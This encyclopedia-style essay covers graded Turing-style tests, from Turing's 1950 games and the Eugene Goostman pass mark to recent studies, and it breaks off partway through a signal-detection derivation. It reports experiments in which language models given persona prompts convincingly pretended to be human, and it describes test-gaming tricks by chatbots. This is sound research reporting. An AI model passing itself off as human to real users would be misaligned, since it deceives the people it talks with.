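# Graded Turing-style tests: scoring and ranking systems by degree of a capacity

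## Turing's imitation game and what its outcome can be

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person holds typed conversations with hidden parties and tries to work out which of them is a computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as "the imitation game", and most accounts treat its result as a pass or a fail. In a graded Turing-style test, a judge still compares a machine with a human, or with something else known to have the property being tested. But the result can take more than two values, such as the share of judges who took the machine for the human, a mark out of ten, or a place in a ranking.

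Grading may look like something that later researchers added to Turing's idea. In fact his own paper compares rates on its second page.

### The games of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a parlour game played without a machine by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C). The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions. They type their replies so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to cause a wrong identification. If asked about his hair, for example, he may answer that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, since the man can type the same thing. At the end, the interrogator must say either that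 X is the man and Y the woman, or the reverse.

Turing then puts a machine in the man's place. He replaces "Can machines think?" with the question whether the interrogator will now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. Answering it means comparing two rates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that interrogators pick the wrong party in 40 games out of 100 when a man plays A, in 38 when one machine does, and in 5 when another does. The answer to Turing's question is "no" for both machines, but the rates also show that the first came much closer to the man's result.

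The criterion's target also depends on how well men pass for women with those particular interrogators in the time available. A machine that caused 25 wrong identifications in 100 would meet the criterion if the men in the example had caused only 20, but not if they had caused 40. Turing gives no estimate of the men's rate.

Eight pages later Turing describes another game, in which a digital computer plays A, a man plays B, and an interrogator must say which is which. This is the version most people mean by "the Turing test". Here Turing drops the comparison with the parlour game and asks only whether the computer could play its part "satisfactorily".

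Interpreters disagree about how the two games fit together. Some think the machine has to impersonate a woman. Copeland (2004), in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing*, doubts this, because Turing gives the part of B to a man and later said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland still uses the parlour game for scoring, with interrogators' errors over the man and the woman setting the level that the computer has to reach. On this reading, the two rates come from different tasks, a man passing for a woman and a machine passing for a human, and there is no particular reason to think the tasks are equally hard. The parlour game would mostly show how easily a competent impostor fools these interrogators.

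Turing also described other versions of the game. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a chess version dates from 1948, in which a player faces a chess program and a human and may find it hard to tell them apart. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury. The outcome is again a rate, but Turing gave no number for the proportion required.

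In the jury version, each juror questions a single hidden party. Turing worried that jurors who dread the embarrassment of being fooled by a machine might answer "machine" every time without thinking about it. The game with two hidden parties prevents this, because one of the two has to be the human.

### Seventy per cent after five minutes

The best-known number in Turing's 1950 paper comes from a prediction and is not part of either game. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This means interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time.

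Competition organisers have read Turing's 30 per cent figure as a pass mark. Warwick and Shah, who organised tests at Bletchley Park in 2012 and at the Royal Society in London in 2014, write in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that Turing "set a pass mark". In London a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, scored 33 per cent, and they concluded that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

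Turing's wording presents the 30 per cent figure as a prediction, not a pass mark. He introduces it with "I believe" and follows it with a second belief about the same date, that by the end of the century people will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. A professor quoted in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* said that 30 per cent was what Turing expected for the year 2000, and that the boundary for passing was the comparison with the man-woman game. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Who are you?* and note that language models now do far better than 30 per cent.

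The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that, in a 1952 broadcast, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. That is a longer wait for what is evidently a harder standard, so it seems unlikely that five minutes and 70 per cent had been the standard all along.

A 30 per cent rate of wrong identifications would also be an odd pass mark. An interrogator who guesses at random is wrong half the time, so one who is right in 70 games out of 100 is still telling machine from human fairly well. Some commentators therefore ask for more. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three scoring methods in use: the figures from Turing's prediction, a requirement that the machine do better than chance at convincing the interrogator, and the comparison with the man-woman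 game. A machine that caused 35 wrong identifications in 100 games would pass by the first and fail by the second. Its result on the third would depend on how often men caused wrong identifications in the man-woman game, which would have to be measured.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed only for his forecast. He never specified a number of trials, which affects how precisely a program's success rate can be estimated. At the Royal Society, thirty judges each met each of the five machines once, so 33 per cent means that ten judges mistook a program for a human. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that program's true rate runs from about 19 to about 51 per cent, so the result is compatible both with a program that falls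 well short of Turing's forecast and with one that judges cannot tell from a human.

The score also depends on how the judges' answers are counted. Judges in London could answer "unsure", and Warwick and Shah count an unsure judge as having failed to identify the machine. They add that the score for the same conversations rises from 33 to 45 per cent if one also counts the cases in which a judge misidentified the human on the other line.

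### Whether Turing meant anyone to run it

Bernardo Gonçalves argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) that the organisers' mistake was more basic than their use of the 30 per cent figure. In his view, they treated the game as a plan for an experiment, but Turing had offered it as a thought experiment to show what digital computers could in principle do.

Part of the case for reading the imitation game as a thought experiment is that Turing specifies it so loosely. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Turing never settles on one pairing or says how many interrogators there should be. Critics have called this poor experimental design, but Gonçalves replies that it is not experimental design and compares it with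 the physicist Ernst Mach's account of thought experiments, in which the thinker varies the conditions and sees what happens to the idea.

Until 1949 Turing's favourite example of machine intelligence was chess. Then the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be spelled out, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that speech sets human minds apart. Turing moved to conversation, which Gonçalves takes as a concession to both. Gonçalves also traces the second hidden player, B, to Jefferson, who had remarked that a real tortoise would soon find a mechanical one "a puzzling companion". Like the real tortoise, B helps expose the impostor.

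Practical tests came later, with the scripted chatbot ELIZA, which its creator, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, described in 1966 as a "striking form of Turing's test", and with the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots. Gonçalves thinks such programs would not have qualified for Turing's test. Turing wanted a machine that had learned to converse, and in 1951 he said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand was a gross form of cheating.

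Gonçalves explains persuasively why the game has the form it does, but is less persuasive in claiming that Turing did not have an experiment in mind. In the last section of the 1950 paper, Turing writes that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast will come from waiting for the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves reads this as rhetoric because, a few lines earlier, Turing admits to offering "recitations tending to produce belief". But that admission covers two paragraphs of analogies, which Turing contrasts with the experiment.

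Elsewhere in the 1950 paper, Turing imagines someone proposing to run the game at once, with a number of interrogators and statistics on how often they are right. He objects that his question is about imaginable computers, not the ones then available, but he does not object to the statistics. The jury test he described in a 1952 broadcast, with its repeated trials and occasional real man, is closer to a usable design than anything in the 1950 paper. In that broadcast, as Proudfoot's article recounts, Turing also allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", which is hard to reconcile with a strict ban on chatbots that use them.

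Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, names the philosophers Daniel Dennett, James Moor and Jack Copeland among those who, like the organisers, take the test as a definite experiment. Gonçalves also grants in the 2025 article that language models now enable machines to pass, which would be hard to say if the test had no outcome. Turing most likely meant an experiment that someone could one day run, but did not design it. Whoever runs one has to choose the length, the judges, the number of games and the threshold, and defend those choices without relying on the 1950 paper.

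### Terms and scales

Many different tests have grown out of these games, and a small vocabulary is enough to describe them all.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The system under test | The computer that plays A |
| Reference | The human or other system whose behaviour sets the standard | The man who plays B against the computer |
| Judge | The person or machine who questions the candidates, or reads their transcripts, and gives an answer about them | Turing's interrogator |
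| Capacity | What a system is able to do, as distinct from what it does on one occasion | A good speller can still spell "rhythm" on the day she mistypes it |
| Boolean verdict | An outcome with two values | "Pass" or "fail" |
| Graded outcome | An outcome with more than two ordered values | 38 wrong identifications in 100 games |
| Ordinal scale | A scale whose numbers carry order only, so that differences between them mean nothing | Places in a race: the runner in second place may be a second behind the winner, or a minute |
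| Interval scale | A scale on which equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the property | Degrees Celsius: from 10 to 20 is the same rise in temperature as from 20 to 30 |

The percentage of judges a machine fools may be an ordinal rather than an interval measure of its conversational ability. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent adds the same share of judges as a rise from 40 to 50, but counting judges cannot show whether the two rises are equal gains in ability.

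Graded outcomes come in four kinds. One is a rate, which combines the judges' individual verdicts of "human" or "machine". The most common such rate is the fooling rate, the share of trials in which judges mistake the candidate for the reference. The numbers in Turing's prediction are also rates.

A judge gives a rating by saying how much of a property a party shows, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5. One conversation with one judge is enough to produce a rating, but a rate requires more than one judgment. However, the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same difference to the judge as the step from 4 to 5, and two judges may mean different things by 3.

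A test that ranks candidates gives each one a place in an order, say from most to least humanlike. This outcome is ordinal by construction, and it depends on which other candidates entered. The best of several weak programs ranks first, but it drops to fifth if four better programs enter, even though its abilities haven't changed.

The last kind of grade is the level of difficulty that a candidate reaches. The judges still give Boolean verdicts, but the organisers repeat the test in harder and harder versions, and the grade is the hardest version the candidate passes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that the imitation game already allows this, since the age or linguistic ability of the human player can be varied. If judges asked to pick out the child cannot tell a machine from a five-year-old but can tell it from a ten-year-old, the machine has reached a definite level.

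## The case for a graded outcome and the case against it

Rates, ratings, ranks and difficulty levels take more effort to produce than a pass/fail verdict, and they make less striking headlines. People who prefer these graded outcomes have four main objections to pass/fail verdicts. Each objection has a reply, and some of the replies are good.

### Where the pass mark falls

Most people's first complaint about a pass/fail outcome is that it needs an arbitrary cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off, so when a candidate scores near it, the verdict depends as much on their choice as on the machine.

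Eugene Goostman, which fooled ten of the thirty judges in London, is the standard example. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human "more than 30%" of the time. If it had fooled one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30% and failed.

A panel of thirty is far too small for one judge to mean much. Treat each judge as an independent trial with the same chance of taking the program for a human. The Wilson formula, a standard way of getting a 95 per cent confidence interval from a small sample, is

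$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share (1/3), $n$ the number of judges (30) and $z$ is 1.96. That works out at (0.397 ± 0.180) / 1.128, which is the range of 19 to 51 per cent given earlier. A program whose true rate was only 25 per cent would still fool ten or more judges out of thirty about one time in five. A program with a true rate of 40 per cent would miss the mark about one time in six. For a result of 33 per cent to exclude a true rate of 30, the organisers would have needed something like 770 judges.

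Much older programs would also have reached the same mark. Murray Shanahan, the professor in Imperial College London's article, pointed out that PARRY, a 1972 program that imitated a psychiatric patient, fooled 48 per cent of psychiatrists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds PC Therapist, which fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot, which fooled more than half in 2011, but notes that these trials were also very small.

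But some pass marks, including Turing's comparison with the man-woman game, have a reason behind them. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *No, the Turing Test Has Not Been Passed* (2014) that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at unmasking it. At chance, the judges have found no difference between the machine and the human.

Even so, the tester has to decide how close to chance is close enough, because no finite set of games can show that judges are right exactly half the time. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) includes this choice in its definition, under which a candidate passes if the judge is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where the tester picks ε. Testers who avoid the choice by passing any program whose result doesn't differ significantly from chance reward small panels. If a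 program fools five judges out of fifteen, the same share as in London, judges tossing coins would do at least as well as the real ones 15 per cent of the time, which is too often for the result to count as significantly different from chance.

A graded outcome shows how close a result was to the pass mark, but it doesn't remove the sampling error, since "33 per cent" is as uncertain as "pass".

### What a verdict throws away

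If two candidates fail a pass-or-fail test, they get the same result even if one fooled 2 judges in 100 and the other fooled 28. That result alone can't show which candidate did better, or whether next year's version has improved. The same problem arises above the pass mark. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that the language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed when instructed to play a persona. A reader who knows only that both passed can't tell which did better.

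Anyone who has the rate can also apply whatever pass mark they like, but they can't work out the rate from "fail" alone. This is probably the best argument for grading, because organisers who announce a verdict have already counted the judges' decisions and only have to publish the count.

The extra information in a graded score may not be about the capacity being tested. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the same work, judges took the 1960s chatbot ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 21 per cent of the time. Both systems failed, but comparing their rates suggests that a simple script is about as good as a large language model. Jones and Bergen found from the conversations that many people chose ELIZA because it did not match their idea of an AI; one thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. A good deal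 of the information in the rates is therefore about what judges expected of machines. For someone who wanted to know which system converses better, the rates would have been more misleading than a report that both had failed.

### Capacities that come in degrees

A more philosophical argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence, conversational ability and most other capacities that people test for come in degrees.
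2. A two-valued answer about something that comes in degrees misdescribes it.
3. So a test of such a capacity should have a graded outcome.

Few people dispute the first premise, that intelligence comes in degrees. Turing wrote in 1948 about the "extent" to which we regard something as behaving intelligently, though he added that this depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing we are looking at (quoted in Proudfoot 2020, *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*). José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2016) criticizes the Turing test as "neither gradual nor factorial", meaning that it doesn't measure degrees of ability or separate one ability from another. A company project called HAL tried to measure degrees. Its developers borrowed the measures that linguists use on children, such as vocabulary, length of utterance and complexity of syntax,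 to give a program an age as well as a pass or fail.

The second premise is weaker. "She can drive" is true of both a nervous beginner and a rally champion, and although it is coarse, it misdescribes neither. A pass becomes misleading only when people take it to mean that there is nothing between passing and failing, or that everyone who passed is equally good.

The conclusion also requires that degrees in the outcome match degrees in the capacity, which neither premise establishes. A higher fooling rate need not mean more ability, as ELIZA shows. A test that can measure how much of a capacity a candidate has should do so, but whether a given test can has to be determined by experiment.

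### Far below and far above the human level

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared eleven proposed tests against a list of desired properties. They wanted a test to produce a number, or perhaps a set of numbers, and to cover everything from low levels of intelligence to superintelligence. They gave the Turing test a "no" on both. They worried that machines in 2007 were so far from passing an unrestricted test that it could offer researchers hardly any guidance.

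Switching from a verdict to a rate looks like the cure, but it only cures part of the problem. Exam designers have a model of this called item response theory, which Hernández-Orallo sets out. The chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question, $c$ the chance of a lucky guess and $a$ a number that fixes how steeply the curve rises. Take his illustrative values, $a$ = 1.5, $b$ = 3 and $c$ = 0.1. A candidate of ability 0 succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and one of ability 1 succeeds 14 per cent of the time. Between abilities 2.5 and 3.5, the success rate jumps from 39 to 71 per cent. Between 5 and 6 it creeps from 96 to 99. The same step in ability is worth 32 points in the middle and 3 at the ends.

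If the imitation game is like a single question of roughly human difficulty, counting successes will separate candidates close to the human level but hardly separate the rest. A tester who wants to compare very weak candidates needs easier versions of the game.

The problem is worse above the human level, because judges look for any difference from a human, including superior ability. A machine that does arithmetic instantly has to pretend that it can't. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed a Turing test because, as a judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". They also describe Matthew Mahoney's proposal to test programs on how far they can compress text, which doesn't have this ceiling. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, with their general knowledge, manage about 1. A program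 that predicted text better than people could go below 1, and its score would keep improving. But compression involves no judge or conversation, so adopting it means giving up on Turing-style tests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Turing claimed only that if a machine can hold its own in conversation, we have good grounds to credit it with our kind of intelligence. He didn't offer a way to measure the intelligence of insects or superintelligences. The reply is fair to Turing, but it doesn't help anyone who needs such a measure.

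### Reasons to keep the verdict

Some decisions need a yes or a no. Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters, to keep out automated visitors, and Hernández-Orallo treats these puzzles as relatives of the Turing test. Even if a website grades its visitors finely, it still has to let each one in or turn them away.

Grading lets people other than the test's organiser set the cut-off. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, propose that a system understands language, under stated conditions, if and only if an average observer's subjective probability that it does so is above a threshold. The people with a stake in the answer decide what counts as understanding for their purposes, so a bank and a games forum could use the same test with different cut-offs. A built-in verdict would force one organiser's cut-off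 on both. With different cut-offs, though, "understands" means something different in each place, and Sugawara and Tsugita admit that this freedom can make communication obscure.

A more serious objection is that some properties may be all-or-nothing. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) says that philosophers who deny that passing the test is enough for intelligence think intelligence is like a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, a germ, while those who accept the test think it is like fluency in Italian. His point is that someone can fake a cold to get out of school, but nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian. The comparison also applies to grading, because fluency comes in degrees, whereas a person either carries a germ or doesn't. Philosophers disagree about which of these consciousness resembles. If a property is all-or-nothing, a score of 60 can't mean 60 per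 cent of it, and a yes-or-no result would at least have the right form.

The last objection is that a score invites small gains that aren't progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports wide agreement that programs entered for the Loebner Prize were designed only to be the year's best competitor, not to develop methods that might lead to a machine that could pass. Shieber objected early on to prizes for incremental improvement. Legg and Hutter think that restricting the conversation topics made this worse, because the most successful entrants concentrated on faking human fallibility. The same problem occurs with ordinary benchmarks, where it is called evaluation overfitting. In Hernández-Orallo's extreme case, a program recognises which problem from a small set it is facing and returns a stored answer.

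Eugene Goostman's record illustrates the critics' objections. It fooled 25 per cent of judges in 2008, 29 per cent in 2012 and 33 per cent in 2014. Each increase was about four points, but the margin of error in 2014 was about sixteen points either way. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, told the University of Reading that the idea behind the character was that a thirteen-year-old can claim to know anything, but his age makes it reasonable that he doesn't know everything.

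But that trick got the program over a pass mark. A graded score rewards a small trick only slightly, while a threshold gives it nothing if the candidate is far from the mark and a "historic milestone" if the candidate is close. Longer conversations and better questions would discourage tricks more than any change in how organisers report the result.

### Four things a "degree" can be

Much of this argument is hard to settle because "60 per cent" can answer four different questions.

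A graded score may measure how often the candidate succeeds. This is the easiest number to get, but it depends on the judges and the conditions as well as the candidate, so it would probably change with different judges or twice as much time.

A graded score may measure how much of the property the candidate has, which is what people usually want to know. A success rate can easily differ from this, because it also depends on how hard the task is. A student who gets 60 per cent of the lines right when translating Dante knows more Italian than one who gets 90 per cent right when ordering coffee.

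It may also say how closely the candidate resembles the reference. Mitropolsky and colleagues have an exact measure of this. The judge talks to one hidden party, which is the reference half the time and an imitator the other half, and guesses which. If the judge is right with probability $p$, the judge's advantage is

$$d = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An advantage of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1/2 means the judge is always right. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The measure depends on the judge, so a very poor judge will have an advantage near 0 over any imitator.

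How closely a candidate resembles a reference system also doesn't measure how much of a capacity it has. Mitropolsky and colleagues describe a reference system that knows a password and, when it acts as judge, asks for it. An imitator that could match the reference in everything else but has never learned the password loses every time, with the maximum advantage against it. A candidate that could hardly produce a sentence would get the same score, as would one that was unmistakably better than the reference.

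Finally, the number may indicate how confident we should be that the candidate has the property at all. This is the interpretation people most often confuse with how much of the property the candidate has. A medical test illustrates the difference.

Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have an infection that a person either has or doesn't have. A test comes out positive for 90 of those 100 and, wrongly, for 60 of the other 900. Of the 150 people who test positive, 90 are infected, so a positive result means a 60 per cent chance of infection. Each of the 150 is either infected or not, so the 60 per cent doesn't measure a degree of infection.

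If all 150 then take a second test that is just as accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's, it comes out positive for 81 of the infected and 4 of the others. Anyone who has tested positive twice has a 95 per cent chance of being infected, but is no sicker than after the first test. To find out how sick they are, a doctor would take their temperature or measure the amount of virus in their blood.

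The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that judges in the imitation game could give probabilities, for instance 75 per cent that A is the machine and 25 per cent that B is. This would record more detail than a bare choice, but only about the judge's confidence in who is who. A figure of 25 per cent would not mean that the machine is a quarter human or a quarter intelligent.

### Moor's inductive reading and Stalker's reply

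James Moor based his account of the test on confidence in *An Analysis of the Turing Test* (1976). He thought it unclear how Turing could replace the question whether machines can think with a question about a game, unless the game had some connection with thinking in the ordinary sense. For Moor, the connection is that the game can provide evidence of thinking. He says we believe that other people think because their ability to think is part of a theory we use to explain what they do, and that we could come to believe a computer thinks for the same reason. He kept this view in *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), which defends the test as inductive and rejects the common idea that it is an operational definition, under which "thinking" would mean passing the test.

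Inductive evidence can be strong without being final. In Moor's example, a machine passes the test, but it is later discovered that a human was operating it by remote control. The pass was good evidence at the time, but the discovery outweighs it.

If Moor is right, the test grades how strongly we should believe that a machine thinks. Doing well in a thousand games rather than ten gives us more reason to believe that it thinks, but no reason to believe that it thinks more, or better. Proudfoot makes a related complaint in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that on Moor's reading we learn nothing about intelligence itself except that it is some property that success in the game indicates.

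The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that success in the test is evidence but objects that Moor leaves out the degrees. He seems to picture a rigorous test as a single event, which an unintelligent program might get through by luck. Shieber's example is a machine that types at random and happens to produce sensible answers. Running many long games with different, skilled participants can make such luck as unlikely as one wishes. How much a success should raise our confidence therefore depends on the number and length of the games and the skill of everyone involved. Turing never said how to convert these factors into a degree of confidence.

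Proudfoot also doubts that Moor reads Turing correctly. In the 1952 broadcast the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. His agreement would be odd if he had meant the game as an indirect way of finding out about inner processes. This is a good objection to Moor's reading of Turing, but it does not refute the inductive test itself.

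The philosopher Douglas Stalker attacked the idea itself in a 1978 reply to Moor. Moor's inference works only if thinking is the best explanation of the machine's performance, and Stalker argued that we can explain a computer's performance better by its physical structure, program and surroundings, without mentioning thought. Turing had made a related psychological point in 1948, when he wrote that if we can explain and predict a thing's behaviour, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in it.

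Stalker's reply may be too strong, because it would also count against human thought. Human behaviour presumably has an explanation in terms of nerve cells and surroundings too, and we still believe that our friends think. A mechanical explanation and a mental one can both be true of the same thing. For example, people who play against a chess program say that it is trying to trap their queen, though its moves also have a mechanical explanation.

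A narrower version of the worry remains. If the medical test came out positive just as often for healthy people as for infected ones, the chance of infection would stay at 10 per cent however many positive results there were. In the same way, success in the imitation game can raise our confidence that a machine thinks only if machines that don't think are less likely to succeed.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined an unthinking program that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, calculated that the table would need about 10<sup>22278</sup> entries to cover fifty exchanges, far more than the observable universe could hold. Shieber argues on similar grounds that a long enough test rules out such machines for all practical purposes. Nobody has a comparable figure for other programs that might converse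 well without thinking, and until someone does, it is hard to say how confident a given fooling rate should make us that a machine thinks.

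## Success rates: how often judges take the machine for a human

A fooling rate is easy to calculate, whatever we should conclude from it about thinking. The tester divides the number of trials in which the judge took the candidate for the human by the total number of trials, then computes a confidence interval for the rate.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, PNAS, May 2026), judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in 185 of 254 games, or 72.8 per cent. These games are the paper's largest sample. The Wilson confidence interval runs from 67 to 78 per cent, about a third as wide as the one for Eugene Goostman's thirty judges.

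The formula assumes independent trials. If ten judges each played 25 games against the same program, one credulous judge could shift the rate by ten points, and the interval would be much too narrow. Jones and Bergen avoided this by letting each judge play a given system only once.

The success rate also depends on whether the judge questions one hidden party and says whether it is human, or questions a person and a machine and says which is the person. A rate of 50 per cent in the two-party test means that judges did no better than chance, but in the one-party test it has to be compared with how often judges call real people human.

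### One hidden party at a time

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, used the version with one hidden party. They recruited 500 paid participants through the website Prolific and split them into five groups. One group played the hidden humans. The other four were judges, who each spent five minutes questioning one party, which was a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and the actual humans only 67 per cent.

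Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as having passed because judges took it for a human 54 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from 50. Judges answering at random would also produce a rate of about 50 per cent, so Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as a check. Judges took ELIZA for a human less than half the time, which suggests they were not just guessing.

But 50 per cent is a strange target when there is one hidden party, because the judge need not call half the parties human. These judges called real people human 67 per cent of the time, so a machine that they could not tell from a person would have scored 67 per cent too. GPT-4 scored 13 points lower, a statistically significant difference, so it would have failed a test that compared the two rates, as Turing's first game does. A judge who met people and GPT-4 equally often and answered as these judges did would be right 67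 per cent of the time about people and 46 per cent of the time about GPT-4. That averages 56.5 per cent, which is poor but better than guessing.

Judges took a third of the humans for machines. Jones and Bergen suggest this happened because judges who expect more from AI become more likely to suspect a real person. If so, the rate at which humans pass will keep changing as people's expectations change, and testers have to measure it again each time.

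In 2012, two game-playing bots had already been judged human more often than the human players were. They were competing in the BotPrize, a contest for programs that control characters in the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. Bots and people fought in the same arena, and players marked their opponents as human or bot during play. The joint winners were UT<sup>2</sup>, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, which the programmer Mihai Polceanu designed to copy the behaviour of players it met. Players marked each winning bot as human about 52 per cent of the time, and the actual humans only about 40 per cent of the time.

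### Two hidden parties and one choice

In a three-party test, a judge tries to tell which of two hidden parties is the human and which is the machine. Judges who can't tell the difference will pick the machine as the human half the time, so 50 per cent is the rate expected by chance. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* uses this design and refers to the hidden parties as witnesses.

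Jones and Bergen ran the experiment first with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge saw a split screen with one conversation on each side and wrote to both parties for up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that they didn't arrive impossibly fast. The judge then chose the party that seemed human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The median game was short, with eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

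Before each conversation, the language model received one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also gave the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

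The table pools both groups of participants, and the intervals come from the Wilson formula.

| Candidate | Games in which judges chose it | Fooling rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | 72.8% | 67–78% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 139 of 247 | 56.3% | 50–62% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 47 of 123 | 38.2% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 of 141 | 35.5% | 28–44% |
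| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 23.3% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 27 of 125 | 21.6% | 15–30% |

(The paper's text rounds GPT-4o's rate down to 21 per cent.)

The persona raised GPT-4.5's rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by 18. Without it, the two models' rates are too close to separate them. The rates therefore describe a model together with its prompt, and are an uncertain basis for ranking the models themselves. GPT-4o comes last in the table, just behind ELIZA, but it was the only language model never tested with the persona. In an earlier test with one hidden party, cited in the same paper, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77 per cent of the time.

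Jones and Bergen don't think that the need for a persona undermines the result. They argue that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would fail simply by admitting what it was. This seems right about what a model needs in order to pass. But they also selected the prompt for its performance, trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and taking the best performers into the main experiment. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human would take.

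The five-minute limit is an obvious worry, and the journal version adds a third experiment with fifteen-minute games that judges couldn't end early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. In this experiment, 205 people recruited through Prolific played 396 games. Judges chose GPT-5 over the human in 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), Llama in 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17 per cent). GPT-5's rate was only just significantly above one half.

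Longer games may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific participants, Llama's rate was 65 per cent in five-minute games and ELIZA's was 27 per cent, and both were about ten points lower in the longer games. Neither fall is statistically significant by itself, but both are in the same direction. The gap of about three points between GPT-5 and Llama is even harder to interpret. If the true rates equalled the observed ones, a tester would normally need nearly 1,400 games against each model to find a statistically significant difference.

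### From a rate to a distance

A rate from a game with one hidden party can't be compared directly with a rate from a game with two. Psychologists can compare them using $d'$ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how well people pick out a signal from noise. This measure differs from the judge's advantage, $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, used in the previous section.

Suppose a judge's impressions of how human each hidden party seems can be placed along a line. They vary from game to game, because some people write dull replies and some judges ask better questions. Suppose also that the impressions humans make form a bell curve, and those a given machine makes form another of the same width. Then $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

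In a game with two hidden parties, the judge gets one impression from each curve and picks the party that seems more human. Subtract the machine's impression from the human's. The difference has an average of $d'$, and because the variances of the two impressions add up, it has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The judge is right whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

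$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the function that gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. Reversing it gives

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(P)$$

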